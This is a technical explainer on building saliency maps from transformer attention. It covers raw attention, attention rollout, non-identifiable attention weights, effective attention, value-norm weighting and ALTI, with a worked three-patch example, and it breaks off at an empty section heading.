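# Saliency maps from the queries, keys and values of transformers

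## Queries, keys, values and attention maps

A saliency map scores each part of an input by how much it mattered to a model's output. For an image classifier, the parts are pixels or small patches, and the map is usually shown as a coloured overlay on the image, brightest over the parts that supposedly mattered most. Researchers use these maps to debug models and check them for bias.

An early version appeared in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013), which ranked the pixels of an image by their influence on the score of one chosen class. If that score were a weighted sum of the pixels, the size of each weight would give the ranking. A deep network is more complicated, so the paper approximated it by a weighted sum near the given image, using the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel as the weight. The class score is the number the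 network gives a class before the softmax, the final step that turns the scores into probabilities. The paper used the score instead of the probability because a class's probability can rise merely because other classes' scores fall.

Their network was convolutional. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced transformers, which already compute a candidate for a saliency map. Each layer computes attention weights, which set how much each part of the input passes to every other part, and displaying these weights over the image takes almost no extra work. But the weights come from only two of the layer's three learned projections, the queries and the keys. The display leaves out the values, which come from the third projection and carry the content that attention moves.

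### From an image to tokens

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied a transformer to images with as few changes as possible. Its vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into square patches. A 224-by-224-pixel image with 16-pixel patches gives a 14-by-14 grid of 196 patches, each with 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values. The model flattens each patch's values into one vector and multiplies it by a learned matrix to produce a token, a vector that represents the patch. It also adds a learned position vector to each token, because otherwise it would treat the patches as an unordered set.

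An extra token, called the class token, goes at the front, bringing the total to 197. It starts as the same learned vector for every image and corresponds to no patch. The base-size ViT passes all 197 tokens through 12 layers, and the classifier takes only the final class-token vector as input.

Attention is the only step in a layer that moves information between tokens. Whatever a patch contributes to the prediction must therefore reach the class token through attention at some layer, so most attention maps start from the class token. However, Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that averaging the patch tokens at the end works about as well once the learning rate is changed, and a model that does this has no class token to start from.

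### One attention head

Each attention layer contains several heads that run in parallel, 12 of them in the base-size ViT. A head multiplies every token vector x by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value:

q = W_Q x,  k = W_K x,  v = W_V x

To update one token, the head takes that token's query and forms its dot product with the key of every token j, the token's own key included. It divides each product by √d, where d is the length of the query, and puts the results through a softmax:

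a_j = exp(q·k_j / √d) / Σ_i exp(q·k_i / √d)

These a_j are the attention weights. They are all positive and add up to one. The head's output for the token is the average of the values under those weights:

o = Σ_j a_j v_j

Dividing by √d is meant to help training. If the entries of q and k behave like independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large dot products push the softmax into regions where its gradients almost vanish.

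The attention weights form a square matrix A, called the attention matrix, with one row for each receiving token. In a ViT with 197 tokens, A is 197 × 197. Each head in each layer has its own attention matrix.

The model then joins the heads' outputs and multiplies them by another learned matrix, the output projection. A residual connection adds the result to the vector the token had before. Next, a small two-layer network called the MLP processes each token separately, also with a residual connection around it. Layer normalisation, which rescales a token's vector, comes before both the attention step and the MLP.

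### Three patches worked through

A simple example uses an image with three patches and a model with one head. The class token is the receiving token, with query q = 1 and d = 1. The example omits the residual connection, the MLP and the class token's weight on itself.

| Patch | Key k | exp(q·k) | Attention weight a | Value v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ln 6 | 6 | 0.6 | (0.1, 0) |
| 2 | ln 3 | 3 | 0.3 | (1, 0) |
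| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | (0, 4) |

The exponentials add up to 10, which gives the weights directly. The head's output is

o = 0.6 × (0.1, 0) + 0.3 × (1, 0) + 0.1 × (0, 4) = (0.36, 0.4)

We take the output projection to be the identity, so o passes through unchanged. With g = (1, −0.5), the classifier computes the class score y = g·o = 0.36 − 0.2 = 0.16. The attention map for this image is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), so patch 1 ranks first.

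### Reading a map from the class token's row

*Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, by Chefer, Gur and Wolf, sets out the procedure for a real ViT, which has a few more steps. It starts with the class token's row in the attention matrix of one layer, usually the last. Removing the class token's weight on itself leaves 196 numbers, which are arranged in the 14-by-14 grid of the patches and interpolated up to the size of the image. People either average the heads first or draw one map per head.

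The best-known maps of this kind come from DINO, a method for training a ViT without labels. In *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021) displayed the class token's attention weights for each head of the last layer, and the maps closely traced the outlines of objects. Maps from a ViT trained with labels do this much less well. *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025), a later account of the method, reports that masks cut from the attention weights overlapped the true objects with a Jaccard score (shared area divided by combined area) of 45.9 for DINO and 27.3 for the supervised model. DINO's maps show where the objects are, but its class token feeds no classifier during training, so there is no class score for them to explain.

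People mainly want explanations of supervised models, but last-layer attention in these models can mislead. *Token-Oriented Semantic Communication with Pretrained Vision Transformers* (2026) uses attention to choose which image patches to transmit. It reports that last-layer attention weights, which are popular for their simplicity, often assign high relevance to background patches.

### Attention rollout

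A last-layer map can highlight the wrong patches. By the twelfth layer, a token no longer represents only its own patch, because the eleven earlier layers have mixed in information from other tokens. A large weight on the token at position 40 may therefore reflect information that came from position 90.

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace the weights back to the input. They start from a simplified layer in which attention mixes the token vectors directly, with no projections. With the residual connection, the new vectors are then the old ones plus A times the old ones, or (A + I) times the old ones, where I is the identity matrix. Each row of A + I adds up to two, so they halve it:

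Â = ½ (A + I)

Here A is the attention matrix averaged over the heads. Rollout multiplies these matrices across all L layers, with the last layer on the left:

R = Â_L · Â_(L−1) · … · Â_1

The map is the class token's row of R, reshaped as before. Some authors omit the factor ½, which changes the scale of the map but not the ranking of the patches. To compute a patch's score, matrix multiplication takes the product of the weights along each path from that input patch up to the class token, then sums these products over all the paths.

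Suppose, for this calculation only, that the three-patch model has a second layer in which the class token puts all its weight on patch 2, and that in the first layer patch 2 splits its weight evenly between itself and patch 1. A last-layer attention map would give all the weight to patch 2. Rollout adds half of the class token's first-layer row to half of patch 2's. After averaging with the identity matrix, the patch entries of those rows are (0.3, 0.15, 0.05) and (0.25, 0.75, 0), so the result is 0.275 for patch 1, 0.45 for patch 2 and 0.025 for patch 3, with the remaining 0.25 on the class token. Patch 1's score includes both what the class token took from it in the first layer and what it passed to patch 2.

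Abnar and Zuidema tested the idea on a small six-layer text model that predicts whether the next verb is singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with a blank and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed. The rank correlation between those changes and the attention weights averaged 0.29 for raw last-layer attention and 0.71 for rollout over 2,000 sentences, but varied widely between sentences. Raw first-layer attention did nearly as well as rollout, at 0.69, which fits the diagnosis that mixing makes raw attention less informative in later layers. On a larger pretrained sentiment model, where they compared the maps with input gradients instead, both correlations were close to zero (0.09 and 0.13).

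The usual check for images is a perturbation test, which removes parts of the input in the order a map ranks them and records how the output changes. If the map is good, accuracy should fall quickly when the highest-ranked parts are removed first (a lower score is better) and hold up when the lowest-ranked parts are removed first (a higher score is better). Chefer and colleagues ran both versions with a base-size ViT on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Raw attention scored 23.99 and rollout 20.05 when the top-ranked pixels were removed first, and 45.55 and 53.1 respectively when the bottom-ranked pixels were removed first. Rollout did better in both versions, but Chefer and colleagues also found that it often highlights irrelevant tokens.

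Rollout has been the default summary of attention across layers ever since, and Dosovitskiy and colleagues used it for the attention maps in the original ViT paper. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) benchmarked 13 methods across seven vision transformers but could compute rollout on only one, because the other six have no attention matrix that links a class token to the whole image. On that model, rollout's maps were stable under small changes to the image but poor at locating the object.

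Depth may partly explain the poor localisation. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, treat R as a product of averaging steps and prove that, once the product has contracted enough, all its rows are close to one common profile. In their models, which predict a person's age from metabolic measurements, the contraction grew stronger with depth. If image models behave the same way, the class token's row becomes much like every other token's row, and the map loses what was specific to the class token. *Token-Oriented Semantic Communication* multiplies the matrices from only a chosen range of layers, and estimates relevance better than either the last layer or the full rollout does.

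### Maps with and without a class

In a photograph of a dog and a cat, a class-specific map for "dog" should differ from the map for "cat", because different parts of the picture support the two scores. A class-agnostic map is the same for every class.

Raw attention and rollout are both class-agnostic. The attention weights are computed before the classifier produces any score, and, as *There is More to Attention* (2025) points out, rollout uses no information from the output layer. In *Decision-Aware Attention Propagation for Vision Transformer Explainability*, Jo, Jang and Park (2026) measured how much a map changes when the target switches from the predicted class to the highest-scoring other class. Rollout scored 0.000 on all four ViT sizes they tested, because its formula doesn't depend on the class.

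The fact that rollout is class-agnostic matters less when an image contains only one object. *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification* (2026) uses rollout on photographs that each contain a single labelled object, because a class-agnostic map still shows where the model's attention is concentrated. It also uses a second method that incorporates the gradient of the class score. Using both methods seems reasonable. Even with one object, though, rollout cannot separate evidence for one species from evidence for a similar one.

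### What both maps leave out

Both maps leave out the classifier, so rollout can at best interpret the features the encoder extracts, as Cui, Fan and Chen (2026) note in *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient*. Inside the encoder, the maps also leave out the values, the output projection, the normalisation and the MLP. For this reason, Rola (2026) restricts every result in *An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout* to the mixing of tokens, and Biccari and colleagues call rollout a diagnostic of how attention spreads and do not treat it as a faithful account of the whole model. Averaging over the heads also counts every head equally, regardless of how much each contributes to the output.

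Attention weights can still be useful despite these limits. Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, accept that attention weights do not directly determine a model's output but still find them worth combining with other methods. A review of visual explanations, *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026), is more cautious and warns that a plain attention map is not automatically an explanation. The values are the easiest to add of the things the maps omit, because the head multiplies each weight by a value in the next step.

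## Why attention weights leave information out

Queries and keys determine how much each patch contributes to the class token, and values determine what it contributes. *Contribution Weights* (2026) writes this as two linear maps. The first is the weighted sum over the tokens, and the second applies the product of the value and output projections to each token's features. An attention map shows only the first, so it leaves out the effect of these projections.

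*Fully Interpretable Minimal Transformers* (2026) describes a model with two-dimensional vectors that is small enough to follow by hand. After a plus sign, the correct output depends on the most recent even number. The plus sign's query and the numbers' keys direct attention to that token, and the token's value supplies the information about the number. A map of the attention weights would show which position the plus sign attended to, but not the number it got from there.

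Patches with equal weights can therefore contribute very different amounts to the class score. Suppose we change the keys in the three-patch model so that patches 1 and 2 both get a weight of 0.45. Patch 1 then adds 0.45 × 0.1 = 0.045 to the score and patch 2 adds 0.45 × 1 = 0.45, ten times as much. With the original weights, the three patches contribute 0.06, 0.3 and −0.2. Patch 1 has the largest weight but the smallest effect on the score, while patch 3 has the smallest weight but lowers the score substantially. Since attention weights are never negative, the attention map cannot show evidence against a class.

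However, a token's key and value both come from the same vector x, so in a trained model a large weight might reliably go together with a useful value. The algebra in this argument doesn't rule that out.

### One score, three projections

A common way to score a token is gradient-times-input: multiply each entry of its vector x by the derivative of the class score y with respect to that entry, and add up the products. The result is the rate at which y changes as x is stretched. Take x to be the vector that enters the three projections, and follow only the route through attention, ignoring the residual connection. Then x can affect y only through q, k and v. If the projections have no bias terms, the chain rule gives

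x·dy/dx = x·(W_Qᵀ dy/dq + W_Kᵀ dy/dk + W_Vᵀ dy/dv) = q·dy/dq + k·dy/dk + v·dy/dv

because x·(W_Qᵀ dy/dq) equals (W_Q x)·dy/dq, and likewise for the other two. With several heads, the right-hand side is summed over the heads.

The term v·dy/dv is the value path, which measures the token's effect through its value with the attention weights held fixed. The query and key terms make up the query-key path, which measures its effect through changes in those weights. A score taken from one projection alone leaves out two of the three terms. In the three-patch model, the value term is a_j (g·v_j), so the attention weight a_j is only one factor of one term. The other factor, g·v_j, comes from the value and the classifier.

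Biases and layer normalisation complicate the identity in real models. *LIG* (2026), which analyses information flow within a layer, writes the projections with biases, as most vision transformers do. W_Q x is then q minus its bias, so each bias must be subtracted before the terms add up. Layer normalisation is a bigger obstacle. In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) proved that gradient-times-input almost vanishes when it passes back through this step. Its total is multiplied by ε/(Var + ε), where Var is the variance of the input and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. This happens because gradient-times-input measures the effect of stretching the vector, and normalisation undoes any stretching. The identity therefore holds after the normalisation, where the vector enters the projections.

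Gradient-times-input can be split exactly into query, key and value terms, but it may not be a good score to begin with. Ali and colleagues want explanations to satisfy conservation, meaning that the scores of the inputs add up to the output. They show that gradient-times-input generally breaks conservation in an attention head, by an amount that depends on how the attention scores before the softmax covary with the token vectors. In the three-patch model, the value terms add up to exactly the class score, 0.16, and the query and key terms add another 0.42. Ali and colleagues' remedy is to treat the attention weights as constants, which removes the query-key path, and this beat the existing methods on most of their tasks. A good map may therefore not need the query and key terms, even though a token influences the output through all three projections.

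Another problem is that a patch's key term can depend on an offset that has no effect on the model. Adding the same vector to every key leaves the model's output unchanged, because the softmax cancels it. *Broken Symmetry in BF16 Attention* (2026) proves the matching fact about gradients: for any one query, the derivatives with respect to the scores before the softmax sum to zero. The offset does change the key terms of individual patches, though their total stays the same. For example, patch 3 has a key of 0, so its key term is 0. Adding ln 2 to all three keys leaves the weights and the class score the same but changes patch 3's key term to −0.15.

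### Different weights with the same output

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) proved in *On Identifiability in Transformers* that when there are more tokens than value dimensions, a head's output does not determine its attention weights.

Let T be the matrix whose rows are the tokens' values after the output projection. A row a of attention weights gives the output aT. Adding ã to a doesn't change the output if ãT = 0. The rank of T is at most d_v, the number of value dimensions, so with n tokens the space of such changes has at least n − d_v dimensions. Requiring the new weights to add up to one reduces the dimension of this space by at most one.

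In the base-size ViT, each head's values have 64 dimensions. With 197 tokens, each row of an attention matrix can change in at least 197 − 64 = 133 independent directions without changing the head's output, or at least 132 if the row must still sum to one. The weights must also stay positive. Softmax weights are never exactly zero, so a small enough step in any of these directions is allowed. Brunner and colleagues compute how far the weights can move before one of them reaches zero. They can move only a little if the weights that would decrease are already close to zero, and there may be practically no room if one token takes almost all the weight.

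The three-patch model has three tokens and two value dimensions, which leaves one free direction. That direction is (10, −1, 0) because patch 1's value is a tenth of patch 2's. Its entries don't sum to zero, so the head's output determines the weights once they must sum to one. The class score doesn't determine them, since weights of (0.3, 0.51, 0.19) also give exactly 0.16 but rank patch 2 first instead of patch 1.

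Anyone with access to the model can read off the exact attention weights it computed for a given image. But the proof shows that two attention maps can look quite different and still produce the same output. We can't tell which differences matter from the weights alone, because the values determine which changes to the weights leave the output the same.

### Could the model's own softmax produce them?

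Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, object that the proof starts from the weights and ignores the queries and keys that have to generate them. Before the softmax, the scores form the matrix QKᵀ/√d, whose rank can't exceed the length of a key, typically 64. The head can produce an alternative set of weights only if the matrix of scores for those weights stays within this rank limit.

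They tested this on film reviews of 66 to 128 tokens, with 1,000 random alternative sets of weights per review, all of which met Brunner and colleagues' conditions. Taking logarithms recovers the scores behind a set of weights, up to a constant for each row. Every alternative needed a score matrix of full rank, above 64, so the head could not have produced any of them.

I would not read too much into the unanimous result. Random matrices nearly always have full rank, so a random search would miss low-rank alternatives even if many existed. Bhardwaj and colleagues postulate only that alternatives become harder to find as keys get shorter, and they accept that the weights can still be non-unique. Their cap also applies to the whole attention matrix, but a saliency map usually comes from one row, the class token's. With the right query and keys, a head can produce any single row of positive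 weights.

Every row uses the same keys, however, and if they stay fixed while only the class token's query changes, the softmax can produce some of the alternative weights but not others. In the three-patch model, the keys ln 6, ln 3 and 0 can never give patch 2 the largest weight, whatever the query, which rules out (0.3, 0.51, 0.19). But changing the query from 1 to about 3.75 gives weights of roughly (0.93, 0.07, 0.001), and the class score is again 0.16.

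In the ViT, each row of attention weights has 197 entries that sum to one, so the possible rows fill a 196-dimensional space. With fixed keys, varying the 64-dimensional query produces a 64-dimensional family of these rows. The rows that share a given output typically fill 132 dimensions. Since 64 + 132 = 196, this rough count suggests that the two sets should generally meet only at isolated points. A head with fixed keys may then have a few distinct rows with the same output, but not the continuous range described in the proof, most of which would require different keys.

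### Effective attention

To remove the part of the weights that has no effect, Brunner and colleagues project each row of weights onto the directions ã with ãT = 0 and subtract the projection. They call the remainder effective attention. In BERT, a text transformer that also has 64 dimensions per head, effective and raw attention are identical for texts of fewer than 64 tokens, and their correlation falls as the texts get longer.

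In *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, Sun and Marasović (2021) used a singular value decomposition of each head's value matrix to find the directions in which attention weights can change without affecting the head's output. They then compared raw and effective attention in BERT models trained for five language tasks, using a classifier that sorts attention matrices by their visual pattern. Vertical stripes mostly come from attention to the tokens that mark the start of the text and the breaks between sentences. On a sentence-similarity task, stripes appeared in 35.5% of raw attention matrices but 13.6% of effective ones, while blocks, which may reflect meaning and syntax within a sentence, rose from 4% to 36%. On a sentiment task, stripes fell only from 17.6% to 14.6%, and blocks also fell. In the last layer, separator tokens received less weight in effective attention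 than in raw attention on most tasks. The class token did not, although Brunner and colleagues had expected it to, based on a single example.

These results suggest that raw attention exaggerates the role of separators, but effective attention has distortions too. In the three-patch model, it changes the weights from (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) to about (0.04, 0.36, 0.1). The head's output stays the same, but patch 2 now ranks first. The values of patches 1 and 2 point in the same direction, so the subtraction assigns patch 2 nearly everything that patch 1 supplied. The weights also no longer add up to one, and in other cases some are negative. Effective attention is the smallest set of weights that would give the same output, and these weights may not resemble the patches' actual contributions.

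Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, reply that the formal arguments against attention as an explanation are incorrect. But one of their own propositions confirms the main argument, that the weights are not unique when there are more than d_v + 1 tokens. They disagree about what follows from this, and propose "efficient attention", which removes only those harmless directions whose entries sum to zero. The result still sums to one, and it is the same for all weights that sum to one and give the same output. In the three-patch model there is nothing to remove, so efficient attention equals raw attention and patch 1 stays first. The two corrections therefore put different patches first in the same head.

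Naim and Asher also claim to prove that efficient attention is never negative, but it can be. For three tokens with one-dimensional values 0, 1 and 2 and weights (0.9, 0.05, 0.05), the direction to remove is (1, −2, 1), and removing it gives about (0.76, 0.33, −0.09). Their proof, by induction on the number of tokens, fails because the induction step requires the first n of n + 1 weights to sum to one, and they need not.

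Their experiments used simpler models than transformers, with a recurrent or feed-forward encoder and a single attention layer. Replacing raw attention with efficient attention left the predictions practically unchanged, as the algebra guarantees. Replacing the attention matrix A with 1 − A changed the predictions. This is unsurprising, because with more than two tokens each row of 1 − A adds up to more than one, which also changes the overall size of the output. I still think they are right that non-uniqueness does not make attention weights causally irrelevant, because any change in the part that acts on the values changes the head's output.

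### How separate are the projections in practice?

If keys and values held much the same information, leaving out the values might lose little of it. In *Do Transformers Need Three Projections?*, Kayyam, Madan Gopal and Lewis (2026) trained models from scratch with two or all three of the projections forced to be equal. The table gives their accuracy on two image datasets and the perplexity of language models with 300 million parameters. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

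| Projections | CIFAR-100 accuracy | TinyImageNet accuracy | Language perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three separate | 0.430 | 0.331 | 5.11 |
| Key = value | 0.428 | 0.334 | 5.27 |
| Query = key | 0.447 | 0.339 | 5.36 |
| All three equal | 0.423 | 0.381 | 6.41 |

Sharing projections barely hurt performance on images. In language, using one projection for keys and values raised perplexity by 3.1%, and by 2.5% in a larger model with 1.2 billion parameters, while using a single projection for queries, keys and values raised it by 25%. According to Kayyam and colleagues, tying queries to keys hurts performance because it makes the scores symmetric. Token i's score for token j then equals j's score for i, which is a handicap when order matters. On the task of reversing a list of digits, the single-projection model scored 0.295, compared with 0.529 for the standard model.

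The image results are weaker evidence than they look. The TinyImageNet models had the dimensions of a base-size ViT, but each variant was trained only once, for 20 epochs on 100,000 images. Accuracies were between 33% and 38%, so the ranking may just reflect which variant learns fastest from little data. The study also has no variant with a shared query and value.

One study found that, in trained models with three separate projections, the key and value matrices had a cosine similarity of 0.73, compared with 0.42 for query and key and 0.31 for query and value. Keys and values therefore seem to overlap considerably, which may be relevant to saliency maps.

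Attention weights would leave information out even if every token's key were also its value. For a given query q, the weight depends on the key k only through the dot product q·k. If the vectors have 64 dimensions, two tokens with equal weights can still differ in the 63 dimensions orthogonal to q, all of which go into the output. The non-uniqueness proof also still holds, because it depends only on the number of tokens and dimensions.

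In some models the queries and keys hardly matter. Rende and Viteritti (2024), in *Are queries and keys always relevant?*, studied vision transformers that approximate the lowest-energy state of a grid of interacting quantum spins. The input is a configuration of spins, cut into patches like an image. They compared two forms of attention that use queries and keys with a third that instead learns a fixed weight for each relative position. On a 6-by-6 grid, all three came within about 0.13% of the exact energy. On a 10-by-10 grid, the version without queries and keys reached a slightly lower, and therefore better, energy than the other two (−0.497184, compared with −0.497108 and −0.497025) in less than half the computing time.

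In single-layer models with queries and keys, the attention maps differed from one spin configuration to another before training, but were practically the same for every input afterwards. The attention map of such a trained model shows which positions are connected, but not what distinguishes one configuration from another, because that information passes through the values.

Rende and Viteritti's explanation is that distant spins are nearly uncorrelated, so the weight between distant patches should be close to zero whatever values the spins take. They expect the same in language and vision when the input is much longer than the range of the correlations that matter for the task. They did not test this on photographs, and they note that correlations in literary texts can extend over arbitrarily long distances. I doubt this explanation applies to an ordinary ViT, because an object may fill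 most of the input image.

### Present or used

The spin models show that a transformer can compute queries and keys without relying on what they contain. Information is present in a tensor if it can be recovered from that tensor, but the prediction uses it only if changing it, with everything else held fixed, would change the class score.

Attention weights leave out any component that all the keys share. *Objects as Addresses* (2026) splits the keys of one ViT head into a constant vector, a part that depends on the patch's position, and a remainder that includes what is specific to the image. The constant cancels exactly in the softmax. If a model stored a photograph's overall brightness identically in every key, one could read the brightness from any key, but it would not affect the attention weights.

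Attention weights also leave out the values. In the three-patch model, where g = (1, −0.5), a patch with value (1, 2) would add nothing to the class score at any attention weight. Its content would still reach the class token and might affect the score of another class with a different g.

Measuring the information present in a model's hidden vectors does not show whether the model uses it. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang, 2022) groups the hidden vectors of text models by attention rank and estimates how much information each group shares with the model's output. With a recurrent encoder and additive attention, which scores tokens with a small network, higher-ranked vectors consistently shared more information. Dot-product attention, which transformers use, generally tracked shared information less well,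 though none of the models tested was a transformer. Shared information is also only a correlation. In a film review where every sentence is positive, each word carries information about the predicted sentiment, including words that could be removed without changing the prediction.

Finding out what the model uses requires intervening on it. *Objects as Addresses* swapped the position component of a query and the attention shifted, which shows that this component controls where attention goes. But the swap also changes how the query interacts with the image-specific part of the keys, so position may not account for the whole shift.

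## Weighting attention by the size of the value vectors

One way to bring the values into a map is to measure the size of each weighted value. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed this for text transformers. They fold the value projection, its bias and the output projection into one function:

f(x) = W_O (W_V x + b_V)

The head then adds Σ_j a_j f(x_j) to the receiving token, and token j's score is the norm (the length) of its own term in that sum:

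‖a_j f(x_j)‖ = a_j ‖f(x_j)‖

With several heads, the method adds up token j's terms from all the heads before taking the norm, so opposite vectors from two heads cancel, as they do in the model. The formula uses only numbers from the ordinary forward pass, so it needs no gradient.

In the three-patch model, f(x_j) is the value. The norms are 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, 0.3 × 1 = 0.30 and 0.1 × 4 = 0.40. Patch 3, which came last in the attention map, now comes first.

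However, patch 3 lowers the class score by 0.2. A norm is never negative, so the patch that counts most against the class looks like the best evidence for it. The norm also weights both coordinates of the value equally, whereas the classifier gives the second coordinate half the weight of the first.

### Large weights on small vectors

Earlier work had found that BERT puts very large attention weights on the separator token, although changing those weights hardly affects its predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues ran BERT on 992 pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs and found that, for separators, the rank correlation between the attention weight and ‖f(x)‖ was −0.69. The largest weights therefore tended to multiply the smallest vectors, which explains why changing the weights has so little effect. The correlation was −0.34 for the class token and −0.25 for commas and full stops.

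This supports an earlier guess that attending to the separator is a way for a head to output almost nothing. The attention weights must add up to one even when no token contains useful information. In that case, a head can put the weight on a token whose transformed vector is close to zero.

For all other tokens, the correlation between attention weight and vector norm was only −0.06, so attention weights don't systematically favour small vectors, but they are almost no help in predicting which vectors are large. Common words also had smaller vectors than rare ones. A word's frequency rank had a correlation of 0.75 with its vector norm but only 0.06 with its attention weight, so BERT seems to reduce the influence of common words mainly through the values.

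The mismatch can also go the other way. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (Bricken and Pehlevan, 2021) found that many value vectors in GPT-2 receive very little attention but are long enough to dominate the weighted sum. The paper recommends giving all value vectors the same length in any model whose attention weights people want to interpret. Training a GPT-2 model this way did not change its performance. Value vectors of equal length can still point in different directions, so this would fix only part of the problem.

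Translation allows a comparison with human judgement, because people can mark which German word corresponds to which English word. Kobayashi and colleagues trained a German-to-English transformer five times and matched each English word with the German word that had the highest score. They then computed the alignment error rate, where lower is better. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8 for attention weights and 25.0 for norms. Averaged over all layers, it was 68.5 for attention weights and 60.4 for norms. Two standard word-alignment programs, fast_align and GIZA++, had error rates of 28.4 and 21.0.

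These figures come from matching German words to the English word the model has just received as input. Matching them to the word it is about to output gave error rates of 47.7 for weights and 41.4 for norms, again in the best layer. With the input word, the layer with the largest average norm was also the most accurate, which would let a user choose a layer without human alignments. With the output word, choosing the layer this way gave an error rate of 83.0. The improvement from weights to norms seems reliable, but a layer's average norm is not a reliable guide to its accuracy.

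### Adding the residual connection and layer normalisation

The norm measures only what attention adds to a token's vector. The residual connection carries forward the token's previous vector, which may be much larger. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2021) extended the analysis to the residual connection and the layer normalisation, which BERT applies after adding the two vectors.

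Layer normalisation looks hard to split between tokens because it divides by a standard deviation that depends on all of them. But if the incoming vector is a sum y = Σ_j y_j, then

LN(y) = Σ_j g(y_j) + β,  with g(y_j) = γ ⊙ (y_j − m(y_j)) / s(y)

Here m is the mean of a vector's entries, s(y) is the standard deviation of the full sum, γ and β are learned vectors, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The split is exact because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means, and every term has the same divisor. But it holds s(y) fixed at its value for this input, so it doesn't show how the divisor would change if a token were missing.

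Each token's new vector is the sum of a part from its own old vector and a part from the other tokens. Kobayashi and colleagues defined a mixing ratio as the norm of the other tokens' part divided by the sum of the two parts' norms. In BERT, this ratio averaged 97.1% when computed from attention weights alone, 85.2% from the norms of the weighted values, 22.3% with the residual connection included, and 18.8% with layer normalisation as well. Rollout's matrix ½(A + I) implies a ratio of 48.6%, which overstates the role of attention more than twofold. The ratio also ranged from 1.3% to 61.3% across tokens and layers, so no fixed fraction would fit well.

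Mohebbi, Zuidema and colleagues (2023) point out in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* that the vector on the residual connection already contains context from earlier layers. BERT may therefore mix its tokens considerably even if the ratio is low in each layer.

Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2022), in *GlobEnc*, added the second layer normalisation, which follows the MLP, and multiplied the resulting matrices across layers as rollout does. They left out the MLP's own contribution because its nonlinear activation cannot be split exactly in this way. They compared the maps with gradient-times-input on a BERT model that classifies the sentiment of film reviews, and the table gives the average rank correlations.

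| Included in each layer's matrix | Correlation with gradient-times-input |
|---|---|
| Attention weights | −0.11 |
| Attention weights, residual fixed at one half | −0.24 |
| Norms | 0.44 |
| Norms and residual | 0.73 |
| Norms, residual and first layer normalisation | −0.21 |
| Norms, residual and both layer normalisations (GlobEnc) | 0.77 |

Most of the improvement comes from the values and the residual connection. Adding only the first normalisation ruins the map, but adding both gives a net gain of 0.04. Accounting for more of the layer can therefore make the map worse if parts that belong together are not all included.

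The comparison also relies on a weak standard, because gradient-times-input has problems in attention heads. Other researchers later removed words from film reviews in the order GlobEnc ranked them, and GlobEnc did worse than the gradient methods it had correlated strongly with.

### Closeness to the layer's output

Those researchers were Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*. They had two objections to the norm. It ignores the direction of a contribution, and it squares every entry, so a few dimensions with unusually large values can dominate the result. Their method, ALTI, instead measures how close each contribution comes to the output of the attention block. Let T_j be token j's vector after attention, the residual connection and layer normalisation, and let y be the output. With ‖·‖₁ as the sum of the absolute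 entries,

d_j = ‖y − T_j‖₁
c_j = max(0, ‖y‖₁ − d_j) / Σ_k max(0, ‖y‖₁ − d_k)

ALTI gives a score of zero to any contribution that is no closer to the output than the zero vector is. It then multiplies the matrices of these scores across layers.

In the three-patch model, without the residual connection and normalisation, the output y is (0.36, 0.4) and ‖y‖₁ is 0.76. The distances from y to the patches' contributions are 0.70, 0.46 and 0.36. Subtracting them from 0.76 gives 0.06, 0.30 and 0.40 before the division. These equal the norms of the contributions because no contribution cancels any part of another.

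The two methods rank the vectors differently when some of them cancel. Suppose a fourth vector, (0, −0.3), is added to the sum, making the output (0.36, 0.1). By norm, patch 3 still ranks first at 0.40 and the new vector ties with patch 2 at 0.30, although patch 3 and the new vector largely cancel. Under ALTI, patch 3 and the new vector are both further from the output than the output's length of 0.46, so both score zero and patch 2 ranks first. ALTI therefore ignores the cancelling pair entirely, including the 0.1 left over after they cancel.

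Ferrando and colleagues removed the highest-ranked tokens in steps, up to half the text, and averaged the drop in the predicted probability. A larger drop indicates a better ranking. They included integrated gradients in the comparison, a method that averages gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one.

| Method | Film reviews (SST-2) | Business reviews (Yelp) |
|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.074 | 0.076 |
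| GlobEnc | 0.174 | 0.118 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.223 | 0.111 |
| ALTI | 0.317 | 0.255 |

ALTI's gain comes mainly from measuring closeness. With ordinary Euclidean distance instead of the sum of absolute entries, it still scored 0.300 on the film reviews, compared with 0.134 for plain norms with the same aggregation. ALTI doesn't include the classifier, so its map is the same for every class.

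### Setting one value to zero

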